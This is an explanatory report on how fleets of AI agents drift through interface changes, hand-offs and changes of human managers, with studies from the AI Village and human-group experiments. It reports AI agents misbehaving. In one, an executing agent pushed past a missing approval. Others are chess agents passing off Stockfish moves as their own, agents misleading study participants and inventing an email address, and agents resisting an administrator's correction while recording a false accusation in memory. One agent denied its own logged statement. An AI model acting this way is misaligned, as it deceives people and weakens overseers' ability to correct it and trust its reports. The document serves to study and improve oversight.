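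Renaming a field matters much less if the agent can see the new name. Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026), in *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, tested a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 300 tool calls. Renaming and reordering fields lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points, and outdated or promotional descriptions lowered it by 1.3. Adding one similar-looking tool lowered it by 4.7. This fits the refund example, where the collector handles every change and the problems start with an agent that can't see the new definition.

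The researchers then had software check each call against the current definition and, if it was invalid, return the specific errors to the model for one more try. This recovered 19 of the 22 calls that the changes had broken, and 33 of 45 in a second set with more severe changes. Repeating the request without the errors helped very little. An operator could place the same kind of check between the collector and the checker, but it would catch only the missing field, because a change from cents to euros leaves the record valid.

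Good tool descriptions can also help. Anthropic had an agent try out a flawed tool dozens of times and rewrite its description, after which other agents finished their tasks in 40% less time. In a live deployment, such an improvement still needs the same checks as any other tool change, because agents that never see the new description may depend on how other agents used the tool before.

### Staged rollout

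Updating a long-running system all at once would interrupt agents mid-task. Anthropic updates its research product through "rainbow deployments", in which the old and new versions run side by side while engineers gradually shift traffic to the new one.

While old and new versions overlap, a tool call can have an effect the agent did not intend. Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, tested two versions of GitHub's MCP server. If an agent creates a code repository without specifying who may see it, version 1.4 makes it private, whereas version 1.3 makes it public. An agent that has read the description for 1.4 can reasonably leave the setting out. With two copies of each version behind the same address, some of these calls reached 1.3, which prepared to make the repository public. The call was valid under both versions, so checking its format would not have caught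 the problem.

Sending each agent's calls only to the version whose description it had read worked, as did having the agent write "private" explicitly. Writing it explicitly also protects against a rollback, which can remove the version an agent expects while its call is waiting for approval. Agents that hand work to one another could likewise state units, permissions and deadlines in full instead of relying on shared defaults.

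Staging also makes problems harder to diagnose when several changes overlap. The three Claude Code changes reached different groups of users at different times, and together looked like a general, inconsistent decline. Anthropic still responded by promising more gradual rollouts for changes that might reduce the model's performance, along with trial periods and broader tests. For a fleet, it would be sensible to introduce one change at a time and log the model, harness and tool versions behind every action.

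None of these reports compares a staged upgrade of a fleet with a sudden one. The case for staging comes from operators' experience and from the naming games.

### Testing hand-offs

A successful result can hide the loss of something important in a hand-off. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), one agent correctly identified that a task was missing an approval. A second step turned this finding into a summary or plan, and another agent then chose what to do. In one case, the hand-off still mentioned the missing approval but described it as a formality, and the last agent asked to send the document anyway.

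The researchers passed 64 hand-offs, most of them damaged, to two executing agents, for 128 trials under each condition.

| What the executing agent received | Recognised that it had to stop | Chose a forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| The hand-off as it was | 6% | 85% |
| The hand-off plus an explicit stop, the missing condition, who could resolve it and a safe alternative | 99% | 0% |
| The unchanged hand-off and an instruction to check for authorisation | 77% | 2% |

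In the last row, a test of final actions would pass nearly every time, even though the hand-offs were as bad as before. The fault would reappear with the next executor that lacked the extra instruction. The researchers chose conditions likely to weaken a rule during hand-off, so the rates aren't typical of ordinary work. The results are still a good reason to test the hand-offs between agents as well as the final actions.

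The simplest hand-off test compares the record with an agreed list of fields. *Machine Learning as a Tool (MLAT)* (2026) describes a pilot system that writes business proposals and uses such a list between its two agents. *Wactorz* (2026) takes the list from a sample of the data an agent actually sends, and flags any field that another agent expects but would not receive. That would catch the renamed amount in illustration (f). An operator could catch the change of units by running a known €120 refund through all three agents and confirming that it still reaches a person.

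*AgentAssay* (2026) adds a test for replacements, based on the principle that exchanging one agent for an equivalent one should not change whether the whole pipeline succeeds. Because agents vary from run to run, the operator has to compare failure rates across many runs. In illustration (g), a new model damages 5% of hand-offs. Twenty trials would miss this 36% of the time (0.95²⁰), and a hundred would miss it less than 1% of the time. Anthropic began with about 20 test questions for its research system. That was enough to detect the large effects of early changes, such as raising success from 30% to 80%, but detecting rare failures takes far more.

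The tests also need fresh inputs after each replacement. *TeamTR* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies teams whose members undergo further training one at a time. Each update changes what the other agents receive, so recordings from the old team no longer represent the new one well. *TeamTR* proves that the resulting penalty can grow with the square of the number of agents if the team reuses old recordings, but only in proportion to that number if it produces new ones after every update. The proof concerns training rather than model swaps, but the same problem arises if an operator tests the fifth replacement on hand-offs written before the first.

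### Versions for shared rules

*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) recommends testing for outdated shared information and for mismatches between agent versions, and putting hand-off rules in required fields instead of prompts. A rule's version number could be one of those fields. If the collector uses version 7 of the refund rules and the checker uses version 6, the harness could hold the refund until both have the current version. During a planned change, it could accept both versions until a fixed date.

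There is less evidence for this than for the other measures. Li and colleagues proposed a versioned record of rules but did not test it, and Kim and Kang's experiments concern tools, not rules. Kim and Kang did find that refusing every mismatch can be too strict. Requiring an exact version match stopped all six pending calls, including three that would have had the same effect under the new version. Checking what each call would do let those three through and blocked the other three, which would have made something public. An operator could likewise let work continue if the refund rules have only been reworded but stop it if the approval limit has changed.

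A version history shows when a rule changed, but it shows why only if someone wrote down the reason. Meiklejohn added a rule against altering timestamp columns at 5:46 one Saturday morning, and the note he saved with it was a single swear word that didn't explain the rule.

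## Evidence on changes in the people in charge

Anyone who took over Meiklejohn's project would inherit his rule about timestamp columns without the reason for it. Direct studies of staff turnover around AI agents are scarce, so it is hard to know how often missing explanations like this harm a fleet. The closest work from 2025 and 2026 covers code maintenance, human oversight and the AI Village, and none of it follows a fleet from one manager to the next.

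Software written by agents still depends on people. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) found that people make almost nine in ten of the later commits that modify it. But it has become harder to tell which people understand the code. Researchers used to estimate this from authorship records, using measures such as the truck factor, the smallest number of developers whose departure would leave a project in serious trouble. *The Substrate Collapse* (2026) cites a finding that about two-thirds of 133 popular code repositories had a truck factor of two or less. It argues that these estimates stop working when AI writes the code, because authorship is no longer evidence of understanding. Instruction files may have the same problem, since agents can draft those too.

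JumpCloud's vendor survey *Offboarding Humans, Leaving Zombies* reports that 55% of organisations have no central way to shut down an agent that goes rogue or whose owner leaves. This is weak evidence, because JumpCloud sells software for managing access and benefits if the gap looks large. The figure also doesn't measure how often agents outlast their owners, or what they do then.

### What leaves with a person

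A successor who doesn't know the reason for a rule can't judge whether the fleet still needs it, and asking the agents may not help. In spring 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro kept a list of discussion threads that it had to avoid to prevent "context collapse within the simulation". Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, traced the list to an older memory entry with a more ordinary explanation. Agents had been talking to themselves in circles on a social network, and Gemini wanted to stay out of it. When Gemini condensed its memory, it turned this into a threat to its sanity, so someone new to the Village would have found a sensible rule with a false reason for it.

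People also know when to set a rule aside. Meiklejohn bypassed his own gate when his app went blank during a concert. A successor who had read only the rule might have left the app blank while waiting for the tests. If the successor had instead seen only the bypass in the logs, they might have concluded that the gate was optional.

If the only person who could approve changes leaves, the agents either keep an outdated rule or change it without approval. A successor who has the authority but lacks the background may delete a rule because it looks pointless. That change is authorised and therefore not drift, but it can still break a convention that other teams rely on.

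The habit of checking is probably the easiest of these to lose without anyone noticing. In 2025 the Village staff found several problems only because they looked beyond the results. In a chess tournament, the only wins by checkmate came from agents that had used the chess program Stockfish instead of choosing their own moves. During a study with human participants, the staff had to stop agents from unintentionally misleading people about payment and ethics approval.

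*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that this ability can fade even if nobody leaves, because long use of AI wears down the skills that oversight requires. It is a position paper, and the experimental evidence is mixed. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (Zhu, Lu and Ding, 2026) cites one study in which people did worse on their own after unrestricted help from AI, and another in which a structured AI tutor helped people learn.

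Colleagues can often manage without knowing an answer because they know whom to ask. Psychologists call this knowledge of who knows what "transactive memory." When someone leaves, the group loses what that person knew, and its members may keep assuming that someone is handling the matter.

Illustration (h) compares two ways of spreading knowledge. Suppose a fleet has 40 rules and two managers, each of whom has a 30% chance of leaving within a year, independently of the other. If each manager knows the reasons for a different 20 rules, the team has a 51% chance of losing at least 20 of the reasons (1 − 0.7²). If both managers know all 40 reasons, the team loses them only if both leave, which has a 9% chance of happening (0.3²). The chance of losing all 40 is 9% either way, so the only disadvantage of the second arrangement is the extra time the managers spend learning.

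### Closing the Village chat

The AI Village provides the closest field evidence, although the people who left were viewers and the staff remained in charge. In the Village's first months, anyone watching could write in the agents' group chat. Binksmith dates this period from April to August 2025, but Tekofsky says the chat closed to viewers midway through the merchandise competition, which ran from 26 June to about 16 July according to AI Digest's timeline. The timeline also mentions a human finding a working link for the agents in mid-August, which would fit the later date unless that person was on the staff.

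While the chat was open, viewers both helped and hindered the agents. Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap* describes how Claude 3.7 Sonnet drafted an email to thank donors and then made up an address for it. A human had to point out that debugging would not make the address real. Other viewers persuaded agents to watch cat videos or give maths lessons in Spanish, and the staff had to start moderating the chat earlier than planned.

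The agents raised money for charity during this period and again a year later, with much stronger models.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Raised | $1,984 | $510 |
| Charities | Helen Keller International ($1,481), Malaria Consortium ($503) | Doctors Without Borders |
| People in the group chat | Viewers and staff | Staff only |
| Twitter | Claude 3.7 Sonnet had hundreds of followers | GPT-5.4 had barely ten |
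| Main audience for promotion | People | Other AI agents |
| Unsolicited messages to people | No approval needed | Needed approval from the staff |

Tekofsky thinks the fall was mainly due to a smaller audience. Most donations in 2025 came from people who were following the agents. Fewer people followed them in 2026, partly because they could no longer join in and partly because AI agents had become familiar from work. She also warns that this was a field experiment and that the world had changed. The table lists several other reasons why the totals might differ.

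The totals are a poor guide to coordination because they depend on donors. The 2026 agents produced more, including several websites, a promotional video and a quiz. People's help in catching mistakes is more relevant to drift, and some of it continued after the chat closed. According to AI Digest's *#rest Collaboration Showcase*, a machine-written summary, a supporter called Minuteandone noticed that links under the agents' videos were cut off and that their thank-you letter generator was misleading. GPT-5.4 had also assumed it couldn't open a YouTube channel, and Minuteandone told it that it could.

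Outsiders like this raise k in the drift equation only if the agents believe them, and the agents were slow to do so during the search for the imaginary contact list. A company's fleet may also have outside helpers, such as a customer who reports errors to one employee. If that employee leaves, the reports may stop or go to an unread mailbox.

During the second campaign, a member of staff still remembered a fact that the agents had lost. For weeks the agents had celebrated beating the previous year's total, which they believed was $232 because they had seen that figure on a page belonging to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In mid-April 2026 Binksmith told them that the real total was more than eight times as high. They accepted this at once and raised their target to over $2,000. Without someone who remembered the first campaign, they would probably have kept comparing themselves with the wrong number.

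### A vote that stood

A month earlier, the agents had responded to a correction quite differently. They were building a role-playing game together under rules described in AI Digest's *Develop a turn-based RPG together while voting out Easter Egg saboteurs!* (2026). Each morning every agent secretly rolled a die, and any agent that rolled a one was a saboteur for the day and tried to hide references to eggs in the code. If enough agents agreed to a meeting, they had five minutes to discuss their suspicions and could vote an agent out until the next day.

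Kozobarich reports that after the copy of Claude Opus 4.5 running in the Claude Code harness had a technical failure, the group voted it out. The next day an administrator explained that the failure had been real. The agents acknowledged this but decided to let their vote stand, and one of them later recorded in its memory that the removed agent had been "falsely claiming platform issues".

The decision had little effect, since under the rules an exclusion lasted only until the end of the day. The agents may also have meant only that the vote was fair given what they knew at the time. The memory entry is more troubling because it contradicts what the administrator told them and could outlast the game. A manager who arrived a month later and read that agent's memory would find a colleague accused of lying and no record that the colleague had been cleared.

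Kozobarich is the only source for this incident, but the game produced a similar mistake. Tekofsky's *Can Agents Fool Each Other?* describes how the other agents grew suspicious when GPT-5 went quiet because of technical problems. DeepSeek-V3.2 then "found" the word "egg" in the spacing of GPT-5's code, and the vote against GPT-5 was unanimous, although it was never a saboteur.

On another occasion the group gave up a correct belief. Claude Sonnet 4.5 announced in the chat that it was a saboteur, then denied saying it. Claude Opus 4.6 produced the time-stamped logs, but Sonnet 4.5 kept denying it. The agent that had first noticed the admission apologised for spreading unverified information. A new manager trying to learn what had happened would have done better to read the logs than to ask the agents.

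The game encouraged suspicion, so these cases probably overstate how often agents would resist a correction at work. Kozobarich thinks that agents usually accept corrections from people but may side with their collective memory when the two conflict, as when they interpreted a denial that a document existed as gaslighting. The $232 figure doesn't fit this explanation, because the agents dropped it immediately even though it had been in the group's records for weeks. The difference may be that the vote was the group's own decision, while the $232 was only a number they had read somewhere, but there are too few incidents to tell.

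All of these corrections came from people the agents could recognise as staff or viewers, and a successor may at first have less authority with them. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, 2026) found that agents could mistake who had authority over them when the setting changed.

### Human groups that replace their members

Jacobs and Campbell (1961) studied in the laboratory how a practice survives when a group's members change. They used an illusion in which a fixed point of light in a dark room seems to move. People normally judged the movement to be about 4 inches. The researchers planted confederates who claimed to see 15 or 16 inches, then replaced them one at a time with newcomers who knew nothing of the plan. The exaggeration persisted for several replacements after the last confederate left, but it shrank quickly towards the normal estimate.

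MacNeil and Sherif (1976), in *Norm change over subject generations as a function of arbitrariness*, suspected that the influence of estimates planted by confederates had shrunk so fast because those estimates were too extreme and too uniform. They ran groups of four high-school students with planted estimates that varied more. After each member had made 30 judgments, a newcomer replaced one member. Groups without confederates settled at around 4 to 6 inches.

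| Share of judgments within the planted range | Moderate: 9–15 inches | Extreme: 15–21 inches |
|---|---|---|
| One confederate left | 97% | 79% |
| First group without confederates | 91% | 63% |
| Fourth | 72% | 5% |
| Eighth | 27% | 2% |

By the fourth of these groups, every member had joined after the last confederate left, so they could have learned the practice only second-hand. Most of their judgments still followed the moderate norm, but the extreme norm had nearly disappeared. The difference is large, although each condition had only two groups.

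Weick and Gilfillan (1971) used a task closer to real work. Three people each chose a number without talking, and the three numbers had to add up to a target. At least 25 procedures would work, some easy and some difficult. The researchers taught each group one of them, then replaced one member at a time for 11 generations. Groups taught a difficult procedure dropped it by the fourth generation, while groups taught an easy one kept it to the end, even though other procedures were just as easy.

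This suggests that an arbitrary convention can survive a complete change of membership if it takes little effort to follow. Even though the researchers told every newcomer the group's procedure, the difficult procedures disappeared. A written rule that makes work harder may likewise need an enforced check, or a reason that each newcomer finds convincing.

### When two groups have different shorthand

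A new manager also has to understand what the agents and their previous manager meant by the terms they used. Weber and Camerer (2003), in *Cultural Conflict and Merger Failure*, studied this problem with pairs of students. Each student in a pair had the same 16 pictures of offices. The "manager" described eight of them in a set order, and the "employee" had to pick them out as fast as possible. One pair first described a picture in several sentences and later called it "PowerPoint". Another pair called a picture "Uday Rao" because someone in it looked like a professor of that name. The average time fell from 249 seconds to 48 over 20 rounds.

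The researchers then merged pairs, so that a manager kept their old employee and gained one from another pair. The average time rose from 52 seconds in the last rounds before the merger to 130 in the first round after it. It was 111 seconds over the first five rounds and 61 over the next five, still longer than before the merger. Both employees slowed down, including the one who already knew the manager's terms. Groups of three that had worked together from the start were as fast as pairs, so the larger size doesn't explain the delay.

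The participants had seen all the earlier times but still expected the merged groups to average 69 seconds. The average was 86. The participants also blamed one another. Employees who got a new manager rated that manager's competence at 4.8 out of 9 and their old manager's at 6.7. Yet the members of the other pair recognised that the newcomer had the harder job.

### How far the comparison with agents goes

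The parallel is closest for private terms. Agents that write to each other for months also develop shorthand that depends on a shared history, and a new manager has to learn it. Model swaps are roughly comparable to the light experiments, with the new model's trained habits in place of the normal estimate. A fleet's rule should be harder to keep the more it differs from what the new model would do unprompted. Chen's finding that condensing hurts arbitrary policies more than general safety norms is consistent with this.

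Unlike anyone in these experiments, a fleet's manager can reset the whole group at once by editing the standing prompt. In the Village, such an edit changed a practice within days. A new manager can therefore repair an agreement faster than a human group could, but can also erase one in an afternoon without knowing it existed.

Misunderstandings may also be harder to notice in a fleet of agents than in a human team. In Weber and Camerer's experiment, misunderstandings caused delays and irritation, and one employee snapped at the manager, "Stop telling me what they're wearing". Agents in the Village agree to nearly every request from one another. If they respond to people the same way, they may act on a wrong guess about what a new manager means and deliver finished work that shows no sign of the confusion.

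Finally, the newcomers in the light experiments were ordinary group members with no power over the others. Weber and Camerer's experiment came closer to a change in who is in charge, since one employee got a new manager, but that manager brought along a colleague and a working vocabulary. A person who takes over a fleet may arrive alone and not know the vocabulary that all the agents share.

### What a handover needs to contain

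| What the successor needs | Evidence that it matters |
|---|---|
| The event behind each rule | Gemini 3.1 Pro's list of threads had acquired a false reason |
| Known exceptions and who may grant them | Meiklejohn bypassed his gate during an outage |
| The new manager's name and powers, in the agents' standing prompt | In the Village, a prompt edit changed behaviour but reminders in chat did not |
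| A glossary of private terms | Weber and Camerer's merged groups needed more than twice as long at first |
| A list of the checks people make by hand, and what they have found | The Village staff discovered the Stockfish games by looking |
| Past results, linked to the original records | The agents believed the earlier total was $232 |
| The outsiders who report faults, and how they do it | Minuteandone caught errors that the agents had missed |

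Someone also has to read the agents' memories before the old manager leaves, because the manager may be the only one who can recognise a false entry, such as the one about the technical failure. Correcting the agents in chat is not enough if the entry stays in memory.

A handover document has to stay short, which is a reason not to have the agents write it. Kozobarich describes an experiment in which the political scientist Andy Hall had agents write a constitution. The text grew from 200 words to nearly 10,000, and the agents eventually spent more time on procedure than on policy. An outgoing manager could instead choose the rules whose loss would do the most harm and explain those properly.

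Zhu, Lu and Ding recommend testing a handover instead of assuming that a document has transferred the necessary knowledge. The people taking over should be able to find the right expert, explain what their knowledge covers and name the questions that remain open. The proposal rests on hypothetical cases, and nobody has tested it on a fleet. In practice, the successor could run the fleet for a few weeks, including at least one staged emergency, while the old manager is still available to answer questions. Weber and Camerer's participants took about 25% longer than they had predicted, so the two managers should probably plan for a longer overlap than either thinks necessary.
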